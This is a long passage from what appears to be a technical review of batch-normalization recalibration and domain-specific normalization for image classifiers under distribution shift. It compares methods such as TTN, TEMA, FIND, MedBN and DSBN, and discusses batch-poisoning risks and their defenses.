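On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, TTN had an error of 11.7% with batches of 200, compared with 14.5% for target statistics alone. The ablations show where this improvement comes from:

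| Weight on the target statistics | Error with batches of 200 (%) | Error with batches of 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (source statistics) | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 1 (target statistics) | 14.5 | 26.3 |
| 0.3 in every channel | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| Sensitivity scores d², without training | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| One trained weight per layer | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| One trained weight per channel (TTN) | 11.7 | 13.9 |

With batches of 200, a single mixing weight of 0.3 for all channels achieves nearly nine tenths of TTN's improvement over pure target statistics. The comparison favors the single weight, because 0.3 is the best of 11 values on the test corruptions, while TTN's weights come from source data alone. Still, mixing source and target statistics provides most of the benefit on large batches, and choosing channels adds less.

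The sensitivity scores are less useful on their own than the single weight. Training a weight for each layer also did worse on large batches, even though training could have set every weight to 0.3. The augmented training images are evidently an imperfect substitute for the test corruptions. They included blur, which overlaps with the benchmark, but the error was at most 11.8% without blur.

The trained weights tend to be smaller in deeper layers. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that style information is largely lost between the shallow layers and the deep ones. Their interpretation fits the experiments on class mix, although training on changes of color and blur may itself have favored the shallow layers.

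Channel weights helped more where a fixed rule worked poorly. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity with batches of 64, error was 77.9% for the rule with N, 74.2% for pure target statistics, and 72.2% for TTN. On Mapillary, where target statistics from two-image batches had lowered the score, TTN scored 56.9, compared with 54.4 for the source statistics. TTN also beat the source statistics on the other three shifted sets, but scored 1.1 points lower than them on Cityscapes, where there was no shift.

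TTN can do worse than the source statistics when most batches hold a single class, or when the batch size differs from the one used to train its weights. When Lim and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10-C images by class, so that most batches of 200 held a single class, TTN's error was 35.8%, compared with 77.6% for pure target statistics and 18.3% for the source statistics. On single images from CIFAR-100-C, its error was 57.7%, compared with 46.8% for the source statistics. Multiplying all the weights by 0.4 lowered the single-image error on CIFAR-10-C from 18.0% to 15.2%, but raised the error with batches of 200 to 13.2%.

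### Leaving out channels that respond to classes

Vianna and colleagues designed Hybrid-TTN for target data whose class proportions differ from those of the source data. Each channel uses either its source statistics or its target statistics, not a mix of the two. They use "TTN" to mean plain prediction-time batch normalization, not the method of Lim and colleagues.

Before deployment, the method runs labeled source images through the network one class at a time. For each class, it scores each channel by the squared Wasserstein distance between the channel's statistics on that class and its source statistics.

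A high score means that a batch of this class would change the channel's statistics a lot even if the images looked like the training images. At test time, the method averages the scores over the classes, weighted by how common each class is. It then keeps the source statistics in the highest-scoring channels of each layer. The share of channels that keep their source statistics rises linearly from 0% in the first normalization layer to 100% in the last.

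The true class frequencies are unknown, so the method runs twice. The first run assumes that all classes are equally common. The second uses the class frequencies from the first run's predictions and produces the final predictions. The method has no settings to tune, but running twice takes longer than plain prediction-time normalization (0.89 seconds versus 0.39 in the paper's benchmark).

The hardest test used CIFAR-10 batches that each contained a single class:

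| Accuracy on single-class batches (%) | Clean images | Medium severity | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 95.0 | 78.5 | 59.2 |
| Target statistics in all channels | 19.9 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| Depth rule with randomly chosen channels | 73.1 | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| Depth rule and scores, equal class weights | 80.9 | 67.4 | 57.9 |
| Full method, with predicted class frequencies | 87.0 | 73.4 | 63.0 |
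| Full method, with true class frequencies | 87.2 | 75.7 | 67.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the depth rule, which leaves more channels out of recalibration in deeper layers. On clean images, full recalibration lowers accuracy by 75.1 points, and the depth rule recovers 53.2 of them even when the channels are chosen at random. Choosing them by score recovers another 7.8 points, and estimating the class frequencies adds 6.1. This estimate becomes less reliable as corruption increases, because it depends on the network's own predictions. At the highest severity, knowing the true frequencies would raise accuracy by another 4.3 points.

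Even the full method beats the source statistics only at the highest severity. For a stream of single-class batches with mild corruption, it is best not to recalibrate.

Vianna and colleagues also ranked six approaches across many combinations of corruption and class mix. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Hybrid-TTN had the best median ranks (1.0 and 2.3), compared with 2.0 and 2.8 for the source statistics and 4.5 and 4.4 for recalibrating all channels. Ranks do not show how large the differences are, and they depend on how many unbalanced cases the test includes. On liver ultrasound images from another institution, Hybrid-TTN again ranked first (1.5), but recalibrating all channels (3.5) ranked above the source statistics (5.0).

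### Three layers out of 21

Recent work on very small devices suggests that leaving layers out can help even when the classes are balanced. Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, recalibrated networks on microcontrollers, where engineers merge the normalization into the convolutions. The saved statistics are gone, but on source data each merged channel still has an output with mean β and standard deviation |γ|. If someone records these two numbers before merging, the device can estimate the output's current mean m and standard deviation s and correct each output y:

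corrected y = |γ| · (y − m) / s + β

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, this raised the accuracy of a merged ResNet-20 from 50.4% to 71.3%, about the same gain as ordinary recalibration.

Rehan and colleagues then recalibrated each of the network's 21 normalization sites separately, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 17 points depending on the site. To see whether a developer could choose the sites in advance, they ranked them on some corruptions and tested the choice on others. Five of the six most important sites were the same for both groups of corruptions. Recalibrating only the top three gave 93% of the benefit of recalibrating all 21. Recalibrating the top eight raised accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 18.4 for all 21.

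Rehan's team found that recalibrating any single site helps at least slightly. This seems to conflict with Nado and colleagues' finding that recalibrating the last layer did harm, also in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C. The results may differ because Rehan's team averaged accuracy at the highest corruption severity, while the earlier result mainly concerned confidence calibration at all severities. In either case, some layers contribute very little by themselves.

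One of the three best sites must be in the network's last stage. The three sites have 112 channels in total, and layers have 16, 32 or 64 channels depending on the stage, so there must be one layer of each size. A strict cutoff by depth would therefore leave out a useful layer when the class mix is stable. Recalibrating only three sites also cuts the additional memory from 12.2 to 1.8 kilobytes, which matters mainly on microcontrollers.

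### A practical rule

For large batches with a stable class mix, a good starting point is to recalibrate all layers while keeping some weight on the source statistics in each. Choosing which layers or channels to recalibrate is worth trying if labeled source data are available, but on CIFAR-10-C it gained only about a point over recalibrating every layer and less than half a point over the best single mixing weight.

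If the class mix may change, it is better to recalibrate the early layers and keep the source statistics in the deeper ones. The cutoffs that worked were 21 of 37 layers in one network and roughly 8 to 15 of 30 in another, so a third to a half of the depth is a cautious starting point. If most batches hold a single class, the source statistics are the better choice in every layer unless the corruption is severe. No evidence supports recalibrating only the last layer in an ordinary network.

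The best cutoff depends on the network, but a developer can find it without target labels by corrupting labeled source images, drawing batches with different class mixes, and comparing several cutoffs. This test is less informative for natural shifts, because nearly all the evidence on individual layers comes from synthetic corruptions of small images.

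## What goes wrong when a prediction depends on the rest of the batch?

When a network normalizes each batch using that batch's statistics, it can give the same image different labels in different batches. Accuracy also falls if a batch contains few classes or mixes several kinds of shift, and someone who controls a few of the inputs can change the predictions for the others. Computing the statistics once from a well-chosen sample and then keeping them fixed avoids much of the trouble, but only while the shift stays the same.

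### One image, two labels

Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" if one standardized activation is above zero and "cat" otherwise. An image with an activation of 3 has a standardized value of 1 in a batch with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it is labeled "dog". In a batch with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, the same image has a standardized value of −1 and is labeled "cat".

Large random batches rarely differ this much. The mean of 100 independent values typically varies by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so most labels that change are borderline ones. But a busy online service batches together whichever requests happen to arrive within the same few milliseconds. A user who uploads the same photograph twice could get two different answers, and an engineer investigating a complaint might not be able to reproduce the error.

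To reproduce a prediction, an auditor needs the image, the weights, and either the rest of the batch or the statistics computed from it. Saving whole batches means keeping other people's images. Saving the statistics is easier, since the 53,000 or so means and variances of a ResNet-50 take up about 0.2 megabytes per batch. The auditor could then rerun a single image exactly, but would still need the other images to find out why the statistics had those values.

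Shared batches also make test results less certain, because errors within a batch are no longer independent. Nado and colleagues expect this effect to be modest when the test set is much larger than a batch. They conjecture that, in the worst case, a test's precision depends on the number of batches rather than the number of images, so 10,000 images in batches of 100 would count as only 100 independent results.

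### Batches with few classes

Small batches give poor estimates of the target statistics. Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, attribute this mainly to the small number of classes in such batches, and only secondarily to the number of images. By their formula, a CIFAR-10 batch contains on average 9.6 of the ten classes if it has 200 images, but only 1.8 if it has two. (The formula treats every way of dividing a batch among the classes as equally likely. Independent draws would give 10.0 and 1.9.)

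How much the class mix matters depends on the layer. If differences between classes account for a share r of a channel's variance, chance variation in the class mix accounts for the same share of the noise in the batch mean. In the earlier examples, r was 0.01 for an edge detector and 0.5 for a deep channel. Su and colleagues illustrate their argument with a channel from the last normalization layer, where r is probably high. A batch also doesn't need to contain every class. Nado and colleagues got good results on ImageNet-C with batches of 100 images, which can cover at most a tenth of the 1,000 classes.

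The clearest evidence comes from changing the class mix without changing the batch size. In *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics*, Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2024) ordered CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. Recomputing the statistics on batches of 64 at the highest severity gave an error of 76.0%. Su and colleagues got 20.8% with randomly ordered batches of 64, using the same type of network with the same unadapted error of 43.5%.

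This problem also occurs in real video, because consecutive frames usually show the same object. Tomar and colleagues added noise, rain or snow to the labeled videos in ImageNet-VID and found that using current-batch statistics raised the error from 70.4% to 92.0%.

As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose TEMA, a running average like the one kept during training, but over test batches. The method chooses m, the weight of the current batch, from 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. It looks for a value that makes the averaged batches contain about as many classes as a training batch, with a small penalty for averaging over more images than necessary. For CIFAR-10, it sets m to 1 (no averaging) for batches of 64 or more, 0.1 for batches of 16, and 0.01 for batches of two.

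| Error at the highest severity (%) | CIFAR-10-C, current batch | CIFAR-10-C, TEMA | ImageNet-C, current batch | ImageNet-C, TEMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 16 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Batches of 4 | 31.6 | 21.3 | 83.1 | 69.8 |
| Batches of 2 | 38.6 | 21.6 | 92.7 | 74.9 |
| Single images | 89.8 | 25.0 | 99.2 | 84.7 |

Averaging the statistics over batches removes most of the extra error caused by small batches, although with single images on ImageNet-C it is still worse than using the source statistics, which give an error of 82.0%. Averaging over more batches adds images as well as classes, so these results do not show that class diversity is the main cause.

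The full method also mixes in source statistics, with a weight of up to one half that is larger in layers where the source and target statistics differ more. This is the opposite of the earlier calculation, in which a larger shift made the source mean less useful. Su and colleagues justify this weighting as a way to keep the network stable. The full method lowered the error on single ImageNet-C images from 84.7% to 68.8%. They did not try a fixed source weight with the same running average, so the improvement may come from mixing in source statistics at all rather than from how they chose the weights.

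TEMA relies on classes arriving in random order. If a camera films only dogs for an hour, its running average will gradually become an average over dogs. Tomar and colleagues tested a similar running average on their class-ordered CIFAR-10-C stream. Its error was 54.3%, compared with 76.0% for current-batch statistics and 43.5% for source statistics.

### Batches that mix domains

If half of the images in a batch are foggy and half are noisy, the shared mean and variance may suit neither half. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with batches of 200, Su and colleagues found an error of 20.4% when each batch had one type of corruption and 33.8% when the types were mixed. Mixing thus removed 58% of the improvement over using the source statistics. In a similar test by Lim and colleagues, mixing removed only about a tenth of the improvement.

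Both tests used the highest severity, so severity cannot explain this disagreement, although it may still explain why Schneider and colleagues saw almost no benefit on their shuffled test. The choice of network may matter more. Lim and colleagues' network had an error of only 18.3% without adaptation, so the corruptions probably changed its activations less and conflicted less with each other.

UnMix-TNS, the method that Tomar and colleagues propose, stores K sets of means and variances in each layer instead of one. They used 16 sets for most tests and 128 for mixed domains. The sets start as random variations on the source statistics, and the method then works as follows:

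1. For each image, compute the mean and variance of every channel over that image alone.
2. Measure how similar the image's means are to those in each stored set, and turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
3. In each set, replace a share of the statistics, equal to the set's weight, with the image's own statistics.
4. Combine all K sets into one mean and variance per channel, and normalize the image with them.
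5. Update the stored sets, changing those most similar to the new images the most.

Step 4 gives every set equal weight, so the image's own statistics make up only 1/K of the mean. A long run of dog images mostly updates the sets whose statistics are already close to those of dog images, while the other sets keep their statistics from earlier images. This protects the statistics from a skewed class mix, but it does much less to separate domains, because a foggy image and a noisy one are both normalized mainly by the average of all the sets.

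The results fit this reading. UnMix-TNS had an error of 27.0% on the class-ordered CIFAR-10-C stream with one corruption at a time. When the stream also mixed corruptions, its error was 41.9%, only slightly below the 43.5% with source statistics. On the mixed versions of CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, its error was 3.6 and 2.3 points higher than with source statistics, respectively. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design UnMix-TNS primarily for mixed domains.

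*Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIND, a method designed for mixed domains. At each normalization layer, FIND links every image to the image in the batch with the most similar channel means. Images connected through these links form a group, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance. The layer then normalizes each group with a mix of 80% source statistics and 20% group statistics.

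| Accuracy on batches mixing 15 corruptions (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 57.4 | 28.6 | 25.6 |
| Current-batch statistics | 62.0 | 32.1 | 18.7 |
| α-BN | 62.4 | 33.2 | 21.9 |
| FIND | 71.5 | 39.8 | 29.2 |

These tests used a ResNet-50, batches of 64 and the highest corruption severity. α-BN also mixes source and target statistics but does not form groups, so its lower accuracy suggests that grouping helps. On ImageNet-C, FIND was the only one of these methods to beat the source statistics.

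Jiang and colleagues found that the number of groups in the middle layers was close to the number of corruptions, while in the deepest layers it was close to the number of classes. Grouping by class is risky because normalizing a group of dog images by its own mean removes part of what distinguishes dogs from cats. The large source weight limits this effect. A faster variant of FIND skips the grouping in layers whose statistics have shifted little and was slightly more accurate on average (47.2% against 46.8%).

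With UnMix-TNS, a prediction depends on earlier images but not on the rest of the current batch, because the stored sets change only after normalization. But with FIND, an image's group still depends on which other images are in the batch.

### Hostile inputs

When a network normalizes with the current batch's statistics, an attacker who submits a manipulated image can change the predictions for other people's images in that batch. With fixed statistics, the attacker can cause a wrong label only for the manipulated image. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, made images that shift a batch's means and variances so that the network misclassifies other, unaltered images in it.

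The experiments used batches of 200 images at medium corruption severity. On ImageNet-C, five malicious images made the model assign a preselected label to a chosen image in 80.8% of trials, and ten did so in 99.5%. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack, with a success rate of 25.9% for ten malicious images and 92.8% for 40. In a separate test that aimed to cause as many errors as possible, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the remaining ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

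However, this attacker knew the network's weights and could read the other images in the batch. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that such assumptions exaggerate the danger, since users of a cloud service normally can't see each other's images. They tested attackers who knew only the original network and their own inputs. Some attacks still worked, but they concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than previously believed. Their study mainly concerns methods that also update weights, so it gives only indirect evidence about recalibration alone.

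*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the concern to federated systems, in which many devices adapt a shared model to their own users.

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) explain why the mean is easy to manipulate. If m of n values exceed the mean of the honest values by L, the overall mean rises by mL/n. One value among 200 that is 400 above the honest mean therefore raises the overall mean by 2. The median, however, stays within the range of the honest values as long as they are the majority. Pixel values have a limited range, so an attacker can't make L arbitrarily large, but the attacks by Wu and colleagues succeed within that range.

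MedBN therefore replaces each channel's mean with its median. In tests on three corruption benchmarks, it withstood attacks better than earlier defenses and lost little accuracy when there was no attack. But it still computes the variance by averaging squared distances from the median. If the unmanipulated values have variance 1, the same extreme value raises the variance to about 800, so the layer divides every activation by about 28. Park and colleagues also tried a measure of spread based on medians, which defended well but lowered accuracy substantially.

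Filtering out suspicious images is less promising. Existing filters discard images the network is uncertain about, but its predictions on malicious images tended to be confident. When 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were malicious.

Wu and colleagues tested defenses that keep some of the source statistics, which an attacker cannot influence. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when the weight on the source statistics exceeded 0.6. They then used a weight of 0.6 in the earlier layers and only source statistics in the last layers, where the attack changed the statistics most. Together, these roughly halved the attack's success rate against an ordinarily trained network, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Training the network on manipulated images helped further, but attacks with more malicious images could still succeed.

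The danger is greatest for a public service that puts strangers' images in the same batch. If each user sends enough images, the service could batch them separately by user. A factory camera is much less exposed, because an attacker would have to tamper with the camera, its connection or the scene.

### Freezing the statistics

The statistics can come from a different batch than the one being predicted. For each of the 95 combinations of corruption and severity, Nado and colleagues stored the statistics of the first batch of 500 and reused them for later batches. They lost very little accuracy.

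Freezing the statistics makes predictions reproducible, and an auditor needs only one copy of the statistics instead of one per batch. Labels for borderline images still depend on which images were used to compute the statistics, but those images are now the same for every prediction.

Computing the statistics once and reusing them does not by itself solve the problem of missing classes. If the first batch contains mostly dogs, the skewed statistics will affect every later prediction instead of just one batch. However, the operator can take time to collect a large and varied sample, which is impossible when predictions are due in milliseconds.

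Freezing the statistics helps least when the data mixes domains, because statistics from a mixed sample are a compromise between the domains, and statistics from one domain fit only that domain. If the system knows which camera took each image, it can store separate statistics for each camera. Otherwise it needs another way to sort the images, as FIND does.

Once the statistics are fixed, hostile inputs can no longer affect other people's predictions. But an attacker who gets images into the sample used to estimate them could affect every prediction until someone replaces the statistics. Operators should take the sample from a source they control.

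The main risk of freezing the statistics is that they no longer fit when the shift changes. Nado and colleagues did not measure this effect because they stored new statistics for every combination. It could be large. In the reversed test by Schneider and colleagues, statistics from corrupted images raised a ResNet-50's error on clean images to at least 43.7%. A camera that keeps its fog statistics after the fog lifts could therefore do worse than one that was never recalibrated.

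A running average adapts automatically, but it makes predictions depend on earlier inputs again, and it lags behind changes in the data. With single images and m = 0.01, replacing 90% of the old average takes 229 images. That delay was short in the tests by Su, Guo and colleagues, where each corruption lasted for 10,000 images, but it would matter for a car that drives in and out of tunnels.

Another option is to keep normalizing with the frozen statistics and compute statistics on recent batches only for monitoring. If the two differed greatly, someone would check a few labeled images and, if necessary, collect a new sample. The labels matter because a change in the class mix can cause the same difference as a change in the weather.

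## What changes if each domain has its own normalization during training?

If each domain has its own normalization during training, the network's weights can adapt to the new statistics, whereas recalibration leaves the weights unchanged. On common domain-adaptation benchmarks, separate normalization has added roughly one to seven points of accuracy to existing training methods. However, most of these methods need target images during training, and someone usually has to specify each image's domain at test time.

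Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labeled source images and unlabeled target images together, whereas recalibration starts from a finished network. Adaptation therefore requires the source data and a new training run for each target domain. You et al. found that recalibrating with target statistics made the features more useful, but the features no longer matched the old classifier. Adaptation could solve this problem by training the classifier on features normalized in the new way, so that it can learn to use them.

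### Why pooled batches blur the statistics

Many adaptation methods put source and target images in the same batch, so each normalization layer computes one mean and one variance for both. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Normalization*, argue that this distorts the features. In the earlier one-channel example, the source data have mean 2 and variance 1, and the target data have mean 4 and variance 0.25. A batch drawn equally from both has mean 3 and variance 1.625, of which 1 comes from the gap between the two means. A source activation of 3 then becomes 0, while the matching target activation of 4.5 becomes 1.18. Normalizing each domain separately would map both to 1, but with shared statistics later layers receive different values for the same content.

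Passing each domain through the network in its own batch removes this difference, because each domain is then centered and scaled by its own statistics. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, call this a weak form of alignment and prefer it to stronger forms because the domains may contain different classes. In one of their tests, the target data had only 10 of the 31 source classes. DANN, which trains the network to make source and target features indistinguishable, lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 42.2%. Their method reached 84.7%, but it combines separate batches with two new losses, so the result does not show how much the separate batches contributed.

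Even when source and target data are in separate batches, an ordinary layer keeps a single running average for use at test time. If source and target batches alternate, the saved mean in the example settles near 3 and the saved variance near 0.625, which fit neither domain. The target activation of 4.5 is normalized to 1.9 instead of 1. The network needs either recomputed target statistics or a separate running average for each domain.

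### AutoDIAL: learning how much to separate

Carlucci, Porzi and colleagues (2017), in *AutoDIAL*, let training determine how far each layer separates the domains. Each domain is normalized by a mixture in which its own data have weight α and the other domain's data have weight 1 − α:

mean for source images = α · μ_s + (1 − α) · μ_t

mean for target images = α · μ_t + (1 − α) · μ_s

The variances are those of the same mixtures, so they include the distance between the means. With α = 0.5 the domains share their statistics, and with α = 1 they are fully separate. In the one-channel example, the two matching activations come out as follows:

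| α | Source activation of 3 becomes | Target activation of 4.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent learns one α per layer along with the other weights. The training loss combines the usual classification loss on the labeled source images with an entropy loss on the target images. The entropy loss is low when the network is confident about its predictions.

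On Office-31, AutoDIAL raised the average accuracy of Inception-BN from 75.5% to 82.2%, compared with 76.7% for AdaBN. It raised accuracy by 4.5 points from DSLR to Amazon and by 6.3 points from webcam to Amazon, two transfers where AdaBN had not helped. On a larger test with 40 classes shared by Caltech-256 and ImageNet, AutoDIAL gained 3.1 points in one direction and 2.1 in the other, while AdaBN gained 0.1 and lost 1.1.

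AutoDIAL also trains on target images with the entropy loss, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the layers. Carlucci and colleagues tested the parts separately on AlexNet. The entropy loss alone had mixed effects and sharply lowered accuracy on both transfers to Amazon. This loss makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right, so it probably needs reasonably accurate predictions to start with. It always helped when combined with the alignment layers. Learning α gave better results than fixing it at 1 in all but one transfer.

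The learned α tended to be closer to 1 in lower layers, which fits the evidence that early layers matter most for recalibration. The pattern was weaker in Inception-BN. The researchers had also fixed α at 0.5 in that network's first three blocks, so the experiment can't show what values its earliest layers would have learned. Wang and colleagues later found learned values close to 1 in a ResNet-50, which means the network normalized each domain almost entirely separately.

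### TransNorm: separate statistics and weighted channels

TransNorm, the method of Wang and colleagues, always normalizes each domain by its own statistics but shares the affine parameters γ and β. It also gives more weight to channels whose statistics are similar in both domains. For channel j in a layer with c channels, leaving out the small constant ε:

d_j = | μ_s / σ_s − μ_t / σ_t |

w_j = c · (1 + d_j)⁻¹ / Σ_k (1 + d_k)⁻¹

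output = (1 + w_j) · (γ · x̂ + β)

The weights w average 1 over the layer and add no learned parameters. According to *Reciprocal Normalization for Domain Adaptation* (2021), gradient descent treats them as constants.

In the one-channel example, d is |2/1 − 4/0.5| = 6. If the layer has one other channel, with identical statistics in both domains, the weights are 0.25 and 1.75. The layer therefore gives less weight to the shifted channel, even though separate statistics have already corrected this shift completely. The formula doesn't distinguish a harmless change of scale and offset from a channel that responds to different things in the two domains. In practice, the weights differ little. In the first layer of a trained network, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.09, so the factor 1 + w varied by only about 10%.

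Wang and colleagues compared normalization methods on Office-31, using a ResNet-50 trained with either DANN or CDAN. CDAN is a variant of DANN that also uses the predicted classes when it aligns the features.

| Normalization | Average accuracy with DANN (%) | With CDAN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, both domains in one batch | 82.2 | 87.7 |
| AdaBN | 82.7 | 86.8 |
| AutoDIAL | 83.5 | 87.9 |
| TransNorm without channel weights | – | 88.5 |
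| TransNorm | 86.0 | 89.3 |

With CDAN, separate statistics raised accuracy by 0.8 points, and the channel weights raised it by another 0.8. AdaBN lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, perhaps because CDAN had already fitted the network's weights to pooled statistics. On four other datasets, TransNorm gained 0.8 to 5.5 points over ordinary normalization.

The researchers also estimated two terms of the Ben-David bound for DANN on the transfer from Amazon to webcam. TransNorm reduced both the distance between the domains and λ, the error of the best single classifier on both domains. The lower λ is some evidence against the objection that matching distributions may leave the classes mismatched, but it comes from only one transfer.

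### DSBN: separate affine parameters as well

Chang, You and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, introduced DSBN, which gives each domain its own complete set of normalization layers and shares all other weights. For an activation x from domain d, which is either source or target:

x̂ = (x − μ_d) / √(σ_d² + ε)

y = γ_d · x̂ + β_d

Each domain also has its own running averages for use at test time. In a ResNet-50, a second set of normalization layers adds about 106,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the network's size.

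Separate affine parameters let the network rely on a channel in one domain and suppress it in the other. They could also undo the alignment, since nothing in the formulas keeps β the same for both domains. And source labels cannot train the target's γ and β, because source images never pass through the target layers. Some other training signal has to come from the unlabeled target images, which Chang and colleagues provide in two stages:

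1. Take an existing adaptation method, replace its normalization layers with DSBN, and train it with its usual losses. They used MSTN, which aligns the two domains and also pulls together the average features of each class, and CPUA, which aligns the predicted class probabilities. The trained network, F₁, then predicts a label for every target image. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.
2. Train a network F₂, also with DSBN, to classify both domains, using true labels for source images and pseudo-labels for target images. The pseudo-label of an image x is the class c with the highest value of (1 − λ) · F₁(x)[c] + λ · F₂(x)[c].

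Here λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the λ in the Ben-David bound. It grows as 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the share of training completed. The early pseudo-labels come mostly from F₁ because F₂ is still unreliable. But λ reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 halfway through, so for most of the second stage F₂ trains on its own predictions.

Chang and colleagues tested DSBN on Office-31 and on VisDA-C, which has about 152,000 computer-generated source images and 55,000 target photographs in 12 classes.

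| Accuracy (%) | Office-31, MSTN | Office-31, CPUA | VisDA-C, MSTN | VisDA-C, CPUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 76.5 | 76.5 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Adaptation method with ordinary layers | 86.5 | 86.4 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| With DSBN, first stage | 87.8 | 87.5 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| With DSBN, both stages | 88.3 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 76.2 |

The gains on Office-31 are small, and the first-stage gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, because Chang and colleagues got 86.4% when they reproduced CPUA, while its developers had reported 87.9% with the same type of network. The gains on VisDA-C are much larger. Repeating the second stage three more times with MSTN raised accuracy further, to 82.7%.

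### The layers or the pseudo-labels?

A further test on VisDA-C used every combination of ordinary layers and DSBN in the two stages:

| First stage | Second stage | Accuracy with MSTN (%) | Accuracy with CPUA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| DSBN | Ordinary | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| Ordinary | DSBN | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| DSBN | DSBN | 80.2 | 76.2 |

Retraining on pseudo-labels helped only when the second stage used DSBN, which raised accuracy by 4.3 to 8.2 points over the first stage. With ordinary batch normalization in both stages, retraining lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with MSTN and 3.2 with CPUA. It also lowered accuracy when only the first stage used DSBN. On VisDA-C, DSBN therefore improves the first-stage network and also makes its pseudo-labels useful for retraining.

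This does not show which part of the domain-specific layers matters. Chang and colleagues gave each domain its own batch even with ordinary layers, so mixing domains within a batch doesn't explain the difference. But if the ordinary layers used a single running average at test time, they normalized target images with statistics blended across domains. Chang and colleagues did not report recomputing the target statistics for the baseline, which would have shown how much of the gain recalibration alone could provide.

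Reviews tend to favor sharing the affine parameters. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) concludes that sharing them works better than separating them in many adaptation tasks, but part of its evidence is TransNorm, whose ablations did not try separate affine parameters. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the domains can share γ and β once separate means and variances have removed some of the mismatch. The published gains of TransNorm and DSBN can't settle the question, because TransNorm's baseline pooled both domains in one batch and DSBN's did not.

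### What these networks must know at test time

AutoDIAL, TransNorm and DSBN store fixed statistics after training, so they can classify single images, and their predictions don't depend on the other images in a batch. But the user has to know that an image comes from the target domain to avoid normalizing it with the source statistics.

Identifying an image's domain is easy for a camera whose images all come from one domain. A service that receives unlabeled uploads from many sources would need a separate way to do it. A new domain has no statistics or affine parameters of its own. An operator could recompute the target layers' statistics from the new images, but the affine parameters would still fit the old target domain.

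### Several source domains

Training images often come from several cameras or collections. DSBN can give each source its own normalization layers and average the training losses over the sources. Chang and colleagues compared this with merging all the sources into one domain, using MSTN:

| Target accuracy (%) | Amazon, from webcam and DSLR | Real-world photographs, from the other three Office-Home domains |
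|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers, sources merged | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary layers, sources treated separately in the loss | 69.9 | 81.4 |
| DSBN, sources merged | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| DSBN, sources separate | 75.6 | 83.0 |

Treating the sources separately helped more when each also had its own normalization. With ordinary normalization layers, separate treatment lowered accuracy on Amazon. On the two easier Office-31 targets, every version scored above 99%, so there was little room for improvement.

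*Improving Transferability of Domain Adaptation Networks Through Domain Alignment Layers* (2021) describes MS-DIAL, which normalizes each source separately but then applies the same affine step to all of them. At test time, both MS-DIAL and DSBN use only the target's layers, so the user doesn't need to know which source an image most resembles.

### When nobody recorded the source domains

Images collected from the web rarely come with a list of the cameras or styles they represent. Mancini, Porzi and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting Domain Adaptation by Discovering Latent Domains*, train a network to infer the source domains itself. The user chooses how many there are. A small side branch predicts, for each source image i, the probability w_id that it belongs to domain d. Each normalization layer then computes weighted statistics and combines the results:

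μ_d = Σ_i w_id · x_i / Σ_i w_id

output for image i = Σ_d w_id · (x_i − μ_d) / √(σ_d² + ε)

The variance uses the same weights as the mean. If the probabilities are all 0 or 1, this is ordinary normalization within each domain.

When the branch splits its probability between domains, the output can be wrong for all of them. Suppose one domain has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. An activation of 3 normalizes to 1 with the first domain's statistics and to −2 with the second's. If the branch gives the domains probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is the weighted average, 0.1. The training loss therefore includes a term that rewards confident domain assignments. It also includes a classification loss on source images, an entropy loss on target images, and a loss for any source images with a recorded domain.

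The side branch leaves the main network at an early layer, because deeper features contain less information about the domain. The branch produces one set of probabilities per image, which all the normalization layers share. Mancini and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier multi-source methods by a large margin.

This version still assumes the user knows which images are target images. *Inferring Latent Domains for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2021) extends the method to several target domains and learns to assign target images to domains too. UnMix-TNS and FIND also sort images by their statistics, but they do so at test time with an already trained network, without training a branch to recognize domains.

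### Clean and attacked images

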